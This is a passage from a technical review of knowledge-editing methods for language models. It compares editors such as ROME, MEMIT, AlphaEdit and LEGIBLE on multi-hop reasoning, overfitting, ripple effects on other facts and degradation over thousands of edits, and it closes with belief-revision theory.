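The first term is ordinary training on the new statement and its paraphrases. In the fraction, *d*(*s*) is a phrase describing the bridge, *o* is the new object and *t* is the layer at which the model finishes drawing on the bridge. The last term keeps the same phrase from shifting for three other people. The weight of the added terms is *w*. The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions.

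| Editor | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, asked about the original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row shows that these models combine facts they learned in ordinary training only about half the time. It is odd that an edited fact should do better, and Shi explains it by claiming that models also store much of their own knowledge as words to produce. For 1,302 facts about who wrote a given work, the author's name was among the ten most likely tokens 78% of the time at the end of "was written by", but almost never at the phrase "the person who wrote" that work. Supplying the reference state there raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 0.27 to 0.39. If Shi is right, editing aggravates a weakness the model already had.

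A control experiment supports this explanation. Shi changed only the target for the bridge in LEGIBLE. When the target was the vector that makes the model output the new object, accuracy was 0.22 or 0.23, below plain fine-tuning. When it was the object's input embedding, the vector that represents the object before the first layer, accuracy was 0.25 to 0.27. Only states the model produced by processing the entity led to large gains.

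AlphaEdit is an exception. It nearly matches the unedited model on these questions, although it does nothing to the bridge directly. It changes early feed-forward layers at the subject's name, where the model seems to store its own facts. After the edit, the bridge resembled the new entity more than the old one in 68% of the relevant layers. The problem with form is therefore more a problem of fine-tuning than of weight editing in general.

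AlphaEdit fails on the opposite questions. When the edited fact comes second, the question never names that fact's subject, so the edit key does not appear, and accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.12. This agrees with the ROME results on GPT-J, where an edit at layer 5 did better when the edited fact came first (28.3%) than when it came second (3.9%). Fine-tuning has the reverse pattern. A single "multi-hop" score for either kind of editor mostly depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

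The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results need independent replication. Its scoring is lenient, since an answer passes if the right name appears anywhere in the short output to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule, which also rejects any output that names the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE fell to 0.50 on Qwen2.5, the unedited model to 0.35 and fine-tuning to 0.15, but their order stayed the same. LEGIBLE also disturbs other facts more than AlphaEdit. In Qwen2.5 it preserved 66% of the same-relation facts about other subjects, compared with 98% for AlphaEdit and 42% for fine-tuning.

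### CaKE and the two-hop curse

CaKE is based on a different explanation, that the model has had no practice using the new fact. Its practice questions are meant to exercise the layers that chained recall needs. This looked effective on the GPT-2 models, but on Qwen2.5 it did worse than ROME in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Shi found that CaKE improved only the multi-hop answers already in its training text. On the 213 questions, it was no better than fine-tuning on paraphrases. In both papers, practice data no longer helps much on newer models, at least on the questions that test inference most directly.

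The phrase "two-hop curse" comes from a 2024 paper by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, who reported that models trained on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" fail to learn that A leads to C. Shi describes their semi-synthetic benchmark as linking invented people to real things, such as the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works, and then asking which city that bridge is in. The model never sees the question during training and must answer without writing out any reasoning. Balesni and colleagues tried adding a training signal at the linking object, aimed at either the word to be produced or its input embedding. In Shi's rerun with Llama-3 8B, the model answered 17% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning and between 16% and 22% with the added signals. It answered 49% with LEGIBLE, and 67% when the question named the real object. Training here adds facts about new people without overwriting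 old ones, so the failure does not depend on competition from a previous answer.

### Is the test at fault?

Ye and colleagues question the expectation behind most of these benchmarks that changing a model's answer to one prompt should by itself change its answer to a different, longer prompt. They call this effect direct generalization, and their identifiability argument gives a mathematical reason not to count on it.

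1. A language model is a collection of probability distributions over the next token, one for each possible beginning of a text (a prefix).
2. An edit asks the model to match a target distribution *p* over the edit text. The standard measure of mismatch adds up terms only for the prefixes that *p* can produce:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_{\theta'}) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{P_{\theta'}(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\right]$$

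3. A multi-hop question is not part of the edit text, so *p* gives it probability zero and no term in the sum depends on how the model completes it.
4. Two edited models can therefore both reach a mismatch of zero and still complete the multi-hop question differently.
5. Whatever selects one of these models over the other must come from outside the edit request, for instance from the weights before the edit, the choice of layer or the optimizer.

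For Santos, one perfectly edited model names the British monarch as his head of state and another names the Portuguese president.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that generalization is not guaranteed, and leaves open how often edits generalize. Edits often carry over to paraphrases, for example, even though these are also absent from the edit text. The argument also treats an edit as just fitting a text, whereas ROME chooses the one matrix that fits the text while disturbing existing memory least. The mathematics does not settle whether choosing the matrix this way favors ones that support inference.

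Ye and colleagues give a good example of how much the unintended choices matter. ROME, MEMIT and many successors search for the new value vector in very large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, and shrink the vector whenever it grows beyond a set limit. On Llama-3.1 8B, MEMIT's vectors were much longer than the model's normal ones, even after shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.01 and up to 100 steps instead of 25, their lengths returned to the normal range. The slower search also outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT with three added constraints against overfitting, on every measure. Both searches satisfied the edit request but behaved differently elsewhere. However, the experiment covers one model and one benchmark, and it measured ordinary edit success and overfitting rather than reasoning in conversation.

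They then tested edited models in ordinary use, putting each multi-hop question in the model's normal chat format with no instruction to think step by step. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia. The question asks for a famous food of the city he comes from, and the right answer is cheesesteaks. The edited fact comes first in this kind of question, because the model needs the city before it can name the food. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 on whether it reasoned from the new fact, and the table shows the averages rescaled to 100.

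| Editor | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME, which dates from 2022, does surprisingly well here. It averaged 65.8 on Qwen3.5, where 56.7% of the replies received full marks and 24.2% received zero, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or ignored it. Human raters who scored 100 replies mostly agreed with the automatic judge (a correlation of 0.88).

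Ye and colleagues explain the result through composition, treating each relation as a function. The edit changes one value of the function "country of citizenship" and leaves the function "head of state" as it was. A capable model has learned a general procedure for applying one function to the output of another, and if it uses that procedure, the edit itself does not have to change the answer to the long question. They add that scores rise with the model's general ability. This is true of ROME and MEMIT across these four models, but not of fine-tuning, which scored lower on Llama-3.1 and Mistral than on the tiny Qwen1.5.

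The comparison with older tests is looser than the paper suggests, because the tests measure different things. The text-completion test measures how often the new object becomes more probable than the correct answer, which was 30.2% of the time for ROME on Qwen3.5, while the chat test uses a judge's rating of the reply. The two numbers therefore do not show that the same edited model fails one test and passes the other. A better experiment would ask the same edited model the same questions with and without room to reason, and grade both sets of answers by the same rule.

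### Reasoning in writing

The results of Shi and of Ye and colleagues are compatible, because visible reasoning puts the bridge entity into the text. Of the correct chat replies from the ROME-edited Qwen3.5, 81.3% stated the first fact and then the second. Once the model has written "Fernando Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom", it can read "United Kingdom" when generating later tokens. The second lookup then starts from a name the model has read many times, and no longer depends on the hidden state at a phrase like "his country". The edit only has to make the model produce the right word, which fine-tuning does well. Shi's fine-tuned models recalled the new fact between 97% and 100% of the time, but failed when they had ten tokens in which to use it.

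This cannot be the whole explanation. In the study by Ye and colleagues, fine-tuning also achieved perfect recall, yet it scored far below ROME in chat, probably because it damaged the models more. It left Mistral barely fluent. To reason with an edited fact, a model must be able to state it and still know everything else in the chain. The share of replies that reasoned step by step was also measured only among correct replies, so it does not show whether writing out the steps made a reply more likely to be correct. The unedited model reasoned this way in 75% of its correct replies.

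The three accounts lead to somewhat different expectations for models that write long reasoning before they answer. If the order of layers is the obstacle, writing the bridge entity should remove it, because the model processes every new token from the first layer. The improvement should be greatest for ROME and AlphaEdit when the edited fact comes second, because the written name would supply the edit key that the question lacks. Accuracy in that case should rise from a few percent toward the rate at which the model recalls the edited fact alone.

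Shi's account implies a similar recovery for fine-tuned models when the edited fact comes first, but only if the model writes the name. Reasoning that goes straight to "the head of state of his country" without mentioning the United Kingdom would leave the bridge in the same unusable form, so errors should cluster in those cases. Sorting failed answers by whether the name appears before the conclusion could test this.

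Ye and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the model. If they are right, a better reasoner should use the same edit more successfully, with no change to the editor. Of these experiments, only their chat experiment tests edited models with room to reason. They do not state whether Qwen3.5's thinking mode was on, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of words.

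Longer reasoning could also make an edit less reliable. In one reply that scored zero, a MEMIT-edited Qwen3.5 gave the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one. The ROME tests on GPT-J showed that the old answer often survives a weight edit, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to retrieve it. None of the three accounts predicts how often this will happen.

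## Damage to other facts, from one edit to thousands

An edit changes a weight matrix that the model uses for all its facts, so it may disturb some of the others. The damage to another fact depends on how close it is to the edited one. For the edit that makes Santos a British citizen, the closest facts are others about Santos, such as his birthplace. Other people's citizenships are further away, followed by facts with no connection that a person would notice, and then abilities such as writing code. After a single edit, most of the measured damage is to facts about the same subject, but after many edits it can extend to all the model's facts and abilities.

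### Other facts about the same subject

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, studied edited models that answer unrelated questions with the new object. Their example edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs". They call this editing overfit and attribute it to editors raising the probability of one object after one prompt. An editor can do this by making the model produce "Steve Jobs" whenever "Microsoft" or "is founded by" appears.

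Their benchmark, EVOKE, has four tasks that test for overfitting. One asks multi-hop questions. Another keeps the edit's subject and changes the relation ("When was Microsoft founded?"), and a third keeps the relation and changes the subject ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). The fourth puts the edited statement before an unrelated question. The model passes a question if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the new object. The table shows pass rates for GPT-J in percent. The last column gives the share of reworded edit prompts on which the new object was more probable than the old one.

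| Editor | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject | Edited statement first | Multi-hop | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 84.3 | 64.8 | 94.2 | 15.5 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 77.1 | 80.2 | 56.3 | 85.8 | 45.4 |
| MEND | 33.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 84.4 | 54.2 |
| ROME | 6.8 | 79.6 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 17.7 | 82.1 | 39.3 | 50.5 | 95.2 |
| ROME with LTI | 28.4 | 81.9 | 49.7 | 69.8 | 96.3 |
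| MEMIT with LTI | 29.9 | 82.8 | 48.6 | 61.4 | 91.0 |

ROME damages other facts about the edited subject far more than its original tests suggested. On questions about those facts, the average probability of the new object rose from 0.6% before the edit to 54.2% after it, while that of the right answer fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. CounterFact's neighborhood score doesn't measure this damage because all its neighbors are other subjects. Capped fine-tuning appears harmless, but many of its edits had little effect, as it also failed on more than half of the rewordings.

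The damage follows from the design of ROME and MEMIT, in which the edit key for a subject such as "Microsoft" is the same whatever relation comes after the name. Ye and colleagues describe this design as ambiguous, because a weight change meant to update one relation of a subject is also consistent with giving the new object whenever the subject appears. They edited newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with MEMIT and asked about a different relation of the edited subject. The models gave the new object a higher probability than the right answer in 72.9%, 70.3% and 75.3% of cases, respectively.

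For other subjects with the same relation, the rates were 18% to 21%, which Ye and colleagues call virtually no overfitting. That description is fair if these models resemble GPT-J, which favored the new object on 15.7% of such questions in EVOKE before editing.

Zhang and colleagues tried the usual cures for overfitting:

- Loosening the cap on fine-tuning made the edits succeed more often, but the overfitting returned.
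- Writing many facts together with MEMIT changed little, probably because each fact still had only a few training examples.
- Adding paraphrases of the edited statement made every other task worse, since they also teach the model to link the subject with the new object.
- Adding true statements about other properties of the subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, did help.

Their own method, Learn the Inference (LTI), changes the target of the edit. The editor first gives the unedited model the new fact in its prompt and records the state the model forms for the subject at a later layer and its distribution over the next word. It then searches for a value vector that makes the edited model reproduce both without the prompt. The table shows that LTI recovers part of the loss but slightly lowers paraphrase generalization. ROME with LTI still passes only 28.4% of same-subject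 questions, against 80.4% for the unedited model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the constraint on the next-word distribution and kept the one on the subject's state, the method did only about as well as plain ROME.

### Other subjects with the same relation

ROME and MEMIT appear to do little damage to neighboring facts. In EVOKE, they lower GPT-J's score on questions such as who founded Amazon by about five and two points, respectively. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced CounterFact+, which applies the harder locality test to CounterFact by putting the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, the model might have to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" right after a statement that someone else's mother tongue is English.

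The EVOKE task that puts the edited statement first uses the same idea, and its results show how much the plain test can miss. Unedited GPT-J did worse when the prompt began with a false statement, passing 64.8% of questions, because a model tends to repeat a name that has just appeared. Against that baseline, GPT-J lost 32 points after ROME edits, passing 32.6%, and about 25 points after MEMIT edits, passing 39.3%.

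Although a prompt that states a false founder of Microsoft and then asks about Amazon is contrived, real conversations can also turn from one company to the other. The overlap formula suggests why the two tests differ so much. The added statement contains "Microsoft", which produces the edit key again, so the edited matrix adds its full change at that position. Attention in later layers can then carry the change to the end of the prompt. If this explanation is right, the model still has the correct founder for Amazon but cannot reliably produce the name while "Microsoft" is in the text. Asking every question in a fresh prompt would not reveal the problem.

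### Facts linked only inside the model

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, looked for unwanted changes, which they call "ripple effects", in facts with no visible link to the edit. They argue that an edit disturbs whatever lies near the edited fact in the model's internal representations. Damage to facts about the same subject would then be one case of a broader effect.

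They took 30,319 triples about 10,571 entities from a large knowledge graph, edited some of them, and measured how the model's perplexity changed on the rest. A rise in perplexity means the model gives a lower probability to the words that state the fact. For randomly chosen edits, the table compares the change for facts one link away from an edited fact with the change for facts that no chain of links connects to it.

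| Editor | One link, 1 edit | One link, 50 edits | One link, 200 edits | Unconnected, 1 edit | Unconnected, 50 edits | Unconnected, 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −7.1 | 3.2 | 45.2 | 5.1 | 22.6 | 24.8 |
| MEND | 1.3 | 89.1 | 428.4 | 1.5 | 45.0 | 150.1 |
| ROME | −1.2 | 921.7 | 386.2 | 6.3 | 665.5 | 244.4 |
| MEMIT | −2.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

After 50 ROME edits, unconnected facts were damaged almost three quarters as much as facts one link away. With MEMIT, unconnected facts were damaged slightly more than those one link away throughout, though all the changes were small. Distance in a human-made graph of facts is therefore a poor predictor of which facts an edit will affect.

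Wang and colleagues proposed measuring distance by the similarity of the model's own embeddings instead, but this was not clearly better. After 50 ROME edits, the most similar facts rose by 980.8, compared with 921.7 for linked facts. After 50 MEND edits, the most similar facts rose by 76.4, compared with 89.1 for linked facts.

Their remedy, Selective Impact Revision, measures which known facts changed most after an edit and retrains the model on them. Retraining on the five most affected facts reduced MEMIT's rise on unconnected facts after 200 edits from 4.1 to 1.2. Wang and colleagues report that even the best existing editor severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts and that their method cut the effect's intensity by about 55%. The method repairs damage only after it has happened, and only among the facts that someone has checked.

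### Predicting which facts will change

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a way to predict an edit's reach before making it. The gradient of a fact's probability is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that probability fastest. Their indicator, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts *x* and *y*, where *q* is the question and *a* the answer:

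$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

A small weight change δ alters the probability of *y* by about ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ|*q*ᵧ) · δ. If the edit moved the weights along the gradient of *x*, the effect on *y* would be proportional to the cosine between the two gradients. ROME and MEMIT compute their changes differently and touch only a few matrices, so the cosine should correlate with the damage but not determine its exact size.

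On RippleEdits, the correlation between GradSim and how well related facts updated reached 0.85 after ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B.

- **Negation.** After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also complete "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a statement and its negation are nearly the same, so an edit that makes one more probable does the same for the other.
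- **Language.** Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and asked about the fact in the other. GradSim was close to zero, and the edit seldom carried over.
- **Repetition of the new object.** Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model answers "Syria" rather than "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer was closer to that of the edit than the gradient for the right one.

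The edit thus affects a sentence that contradicts it but not one with the same meaning. Qin and colleagues attribute all three failures to low GradSim, but the negation failure occurs when GradSim is very high.

GradSim is also seriously limited as a warning of spillover. It predicts how well an edit's intended consequences follow, but Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between it and results on preservation and relation specificity, the two RippleEdits criteria under which facts should stay as they were.

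In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predict damage from hidden states instead. For each fact, they take the model's hidden state at the subject's last token, in the deepest layer that causal tracing marks as important. They score a pair of facts by the cosine between their hidden states. This takes one partial run of the model per fact and no gradients, which made it 2.7 times faster than GradSim. They assembled 11,427 facts from three existing datasets and sampled 1,000 pairs per model, each with one edited and one unedited fact. They then measured how much the edit changed the model's raw output scores for the unedited fact and the log-probability of its original answer.

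Across five editors and three models, the rank correlation between the hidden-state score and the damage was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim on the same pairs. The advantage was largest on Llama 3 8B, the newest of the models, where GradSim did worst.

These correlations are probably higher than a user would see on ordinary facts, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of damage, and a sample spread out this way tends to show a stronger correlation than a random one. The score also ignores everything after the subject's name, so two facts about Santos whose prompts begin with his name have a similarity of 1. If the sample contains many such pairs, part of the correlation only reflects the known difference between facts that share a subject and facts that don't. Still, an editor can use the method to list, with little computation, which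 facts to protect before an edit and test afterwards.

### Which subjects are risky to edit

Takahashi and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about what a model knows by training small models, with 6 to 24 layers, on invented facts. They used two sets of facts, each linking 200 entities through 50 relations. In one set, the links were spread evenly over the entities. In the other, a few entities had very many links and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge. The models answered about 99% of the questions correctly before editing.

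ROME then edited one fact at a time. The models kept at least 99% of the facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact, but between 17% and 57% of the facts about the same subject, depending on the model. The deepest model kept the smallest share of both kinds of fact.

The edit also pushed the layer's output further for facts about the same subject, as the overlap formula predicts. In the 6-layer model with evenly spread links, the push averaged 19.2 for those facts and 3.8 for facts about other subjects. But the size of the push does not determine whether an answer changes. In the 24-layer model with uneven links, the two averages were close, at 5.9 and 4.7, yet the model kept 99.8% of the facts about other subjects and only 16.5% of those about the same subject.

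In the models with uneven links, editing a well-connected subject did the most damage. The rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94, compared with about 0.3 when links were spread evenly. Takahashi and colleagues measured the loss over all facts, so if an edit mainly breaks facts about the edited subject, editing a subject with more facts will cause a larger loss even if each fact is no more fragile. Either way, an edit to a famous person puts more facts at risk than an edit to an obscure one.

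They also compared same-subject facts that broke with those that survived. In all six models, the facts that broke had relations more similar to the edited one. After an edit to Santos's citizenship, for example, the nationality on his passport would be more likely to break than his height. Facts were also more likely to break if a given shift in the subject's vector moved their final representations a long way. The facts that broke tended to have other objects clustered more tightly around their own object, but the reverse was true in one of the six models.

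### Wanted and unwanted changes together

Most editors try either to spread an edit to its consequences or to contain it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects for the same edits, using facts from RippleEdits. They counted the share of facts that should have changed and did, and the share that should have stayed the same but went from right to wrong. The figures are percentages for GPT-J. PMET is a locate-then-edit method like ROME and MEMIT, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph to spread each edit to related facts.

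| Editor | Wanted changes made | Facts wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 |

On average, edits broke a slightly larger share of the facts that should have stayed the same than they updated of the facts that should have changed. AlphaEdit did the most damage, despite a proof that it preserves sampled knowledge. This may be because many of the facts that should have stayed the same are about the edited subject, and that subject's key is the one direction AlphaEdit has to write in.

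Huang and colleagues grouped the edits by the geometry of the surrounding facts. Facts that should have stayed the same broke more often the closer their keys were to the edited keys, and tightly packed groups of these facts broke most often. Wanted changes were most frequent when key similarity was moderate. When the keys were very close but the facts needed different new objects, the changes interfered with each other.

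They also derive a limit on what a single matrix can do. Let *k* be the edit key, *k*ₙ the key of a fact to be kept, Δ the weight change, *r* = Δ*k* the residual that the edit requires, and *d* the absolute cosine between the two keys.

1. Exact preservation means Δ*k*ₙ = 0.
2. Split *k* into a part along *k*ₙ and a remainder *e* at right angles to it. The remainder has length ‖*k*‖√(1 − *d*²), and because Δ sends the other part to zero, *r* = Δ*e*.
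3. If *B* is the largest factor by which Δ stretches any vector, then

$$\|r\| \le B\,\|k\|\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

At a cosine of 0.8, the largest possible residual is 60% of what it would be with no overlap, and at 0.99 it is 14%. At 1 it is zero, so no change to this matrix can alter one fact and keep the other. Facts about Santos whose prompts start with his name have a cosine of 1, so only the later layers can keep them apart. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8. Holding (0.8, 0.6) fixed requires a stretching factor of 3.7, compared with 2.2 for the plain rank-one edit. The extra stretching disturbs the uncommon directions.

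The proposed editor, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, plans the new values for an edit and its consequences together before changing the weights. It penalizes large changes at keys close to those of protected facts, and large differences between the values of facts with similar keys. It then checks whether the planned values still make the right objects probable, and if too many do not, it makes no edit. Huang and colleagues report gains of at least 7.0% on RippleEdits, both in spreading edits to related facts and in preserving other facts. The editor needs a list of which facts should change with the edit and which should stay the same, and when it makes no edit, the model keeps the old fact.

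### Broken geometry

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, offer a broader explanation of why one edit can damage so much. Models often arrange related things in a shape that matches how they relate. The months of the year, for example, form a ring inside large Llama models. The hypothesis is that an edit must deform this shape to move one item, which damages other facts that depend on the shape.

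To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three different circular orders. For each order, the model learned eight relations, which identify an entity's neighbors one to four steps away in either direction. Facts about the same order therefore constrain one another. For example, if B follows A, then A precedes B. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen. It also correctly answered most unseen questions, such as ones that combine two relations, and its internal representations formed a ring.

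They measured distortion by the distances between entities. Let *D*₀ be the table of distances between every pair of entity representations before the edit and *D* the same table afterwards. The score is

$$R = \frac{\|D - D_0\|_F}{\|D_0\|_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 0 means that no entity has moved relative to any other.

ROME edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered its recall by about 22 points on average. False edits did more harm the further they moved an entity around the ring. The table shows the results for relations the editing method was meant to preserve.

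| Steps between old and new object | Change in recall accuracy (points) | Distortion *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

For the corrective edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues varied the distance of the false edits themselves, so they consider this result compelling evidence, though not proof, of a causal link.

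However, a more distant object probably also needs a larger residual, which disturbs every overlapping key more, whether or not a ring exists. The size of the weight change could therefore cause both the broken geometry and the lost facts. The distortion score can also be high when the ring keeps its shape. If every distance tripled, for example, *R* would be 2. This may be why a score of 1.8 went with almost no loss of accuracy.

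A two-layer model has little room for an edit, so losses of 75 points from one false fact do not carry over to large models. Nishi and colleagues therefore tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, using MEMIT to write 36 false statements about the order of the months. For example, an edit could change the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. As the edits moved the answers further from the truth, the ring of months lost its shape and the model's score gradually fell on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so the false statements also impaired answers on subjects unrelated to the calendar.

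### From one edit to thousands

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) traces such losses to weight changes that are too large. Across 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, it found that one edit changes a fifth of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their value, and a tenth of them by more than 17.1%. The paper calls these changes sparse because most entries change very little, but changing a tenth of a matrix by more than 17% is a lot for a single fact, and the changes from successive edits add up.

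Some editors break down after far fewer edits than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MEND and ROME changed little after one edit but had failed badly by the fiftieth, while MEMIT was still stable after 200. In Fang and colleagues' sequential test on LLaMA 3, MEMIT had broken down by 2,000 edits, while AlphaEdit still wrote nearly every new fact but disturbed many neighboring facts. Suresh and Hariharan saw AlphaEdit's protection weaken after roughly 5,000 edits.

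| Editor, applied repeatedly | Still holding up after | Clearly failing by |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 1 edit | 50 edits |
| ROME | 1 edit | 50 edits |
| MEMIT | 200 edits | 2,000 edits |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 edits | about 5,000 edits |

The table gives ranges rather than exact thresholds, and its rows use different models and measures. The size of the damage also means little once a model has broken. With ROME, perplexity on linked facts rose by 921.7 after 50 edits but by only 386.2 after 200, and the extra edits are unlikely to have repaired anything.

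Whether facts are edited together or in sequence matters as much as how many there are. In their paper on MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single calculation, which did far less damage than 2,000 sequential MEMIT edits did to LLaMA 3. A single calculation balances all the new facts against each other. In a sequence, MEMIT does nothing to protect the facts it wrote in earlier rounds. AlphaEdit adds a term to protect them, which probably explains part of its advantage.

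A single edit can also make a model collapse, leaving it unable to do other tasks, according to two 2024 papers cited by Takahashi and colleagues, one by Wanli Yang and others and one by Akshat Gupta and others. Averages over many edits can hide such cases. In Wang and colleagues' results, capped fine-tuning on one randomly chosen fact raised perplexity on linked facts by 100.8, but 200 such edits lowered it by 2.5. Some facts are evidently much more dangerous to edit than others. A test on a few edits may miss them, and a user making thousands will probably encounter some.

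Recent evaluations test directly for accumulated damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) edits the model in batches of 100 without resetting it, and checks all the requested facts only after the last batch. It then tests the final model on five benchmarks of general ability, including HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. These benchmarks are needed because a model can keep scoring well on facts while its other abilities deteriorate, as may have happened to the AlphaEdit models that wrote incoherent text in Suresh and Hariharan's tests.

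## What should follow from an edit, and whether the model believes it

An editing method has missed an implication only if the edit required it. If an edit makes Fernando Santos a British citizen, the capital of his country has to be London, and a model that answers "Lisbon" is wrong. Many other edits have no such clear consequences, and a low score on those can reflect the tester's assumptions as much as the method's faults.

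### The length of the year under inverse cube gravity

If someone edits a model to state that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, should the model also change its answer about the length of the year?

Under Newton's law, a body of mass *M* pulls on a mass *m* at distance *r* with a force of *GMm*/*r*². Setting this equal to the force that keeps a planet on a circular path gives the time for one orbit, *T*. With an inverse cube law the force is *G′Mm*/*r*³, and the same step gives *T′*:

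$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{GM}} \qquad\qquad T' = \frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{G'M}}$$

The edit does not specify a value for the new constant *G′*, which cannot equal *G* because the two have different units. The value depends on which familiar facts one wants to keep.

| What stays as it is | Length of the year | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's pull on the Earth | 365 days | People weigh about 23,500 times as much |
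| People's weight | About 153 years | The calendar and the seasons |
| Both | 365 days | The Sun has about 23,500 times its present mass |

If the gravitational constant is set to preserve the Earth's year, Mars takes 2.3 Earth years to go around the Sun instead of the observed 1.9. An inverse cube law also allows no stable orbits in any of these worlds. The slightest disturbance would make the Earth spiral into the Sun or drift away from it, so strictly speaking it would have no fixed year.

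If the edited model still answers "365 days", it may have missed an implication of the edit or correctly kept a fact that the edit did not touch. The edit itself does not determine which, so a benchmark could score the answer as a missing ripple effect or as good locality.

### What belief revision leaves open

Philosophers study the general problem as belief revision, which asks how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that editing is a case of this problem and inherits its unsolved parts. They list twelve difficulties, of which five concern what an edit should change, three concern how to build tests, and four concern whether a language model has beliefs that can be revised.

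Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the classic theory of belief revision, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. It treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that must stay consistent. When a new sentence clashes with old ones, the agent gives up those that explain least and carry the least information. The inverse cube law clashes with the usual values for the year, people's weight and the Sun's mass taken together, so the agent must give up at least one of those values. Philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing which, but have not agreed on any.

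Bayesian theories replace all-or-nothing belief with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that the agent updates by the rules of probability. Hase and colleagues adopt this standard, citing the usual argument that Bayesian agents beat others at betting on outcomes. A Bayesian agent can divide its credence among the rows of the gravity table instead of choosing one, but the division depends on the credences it had before the edit.

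Hase and colleagues illustrate this dependence with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of this evidence depends on how many objects the agent thinks it has not yet seen. If it thinks the apple was the last one, it can be certain of the claim, but if it thinks billions remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. A tester who sees an edited model reach an odd conclusion cannot tell whether the model revised its beliefs badly or started from unusual ones, and Hase and colleagues knew of no work on editing that had checked which was the case.

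An edit also often fits several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but people can reasonably disagree about which world that is. The same problem arises when an ordinary edit only denies a fact. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't determine the new address.

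Deciding what should follow from an edit is hardest when the edit is extreme. Testers might, for example, try to make a model state that the moon is made of cheese, to see whether an editor can overturn even a core belief. They would then have to decide whether the model should also say that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

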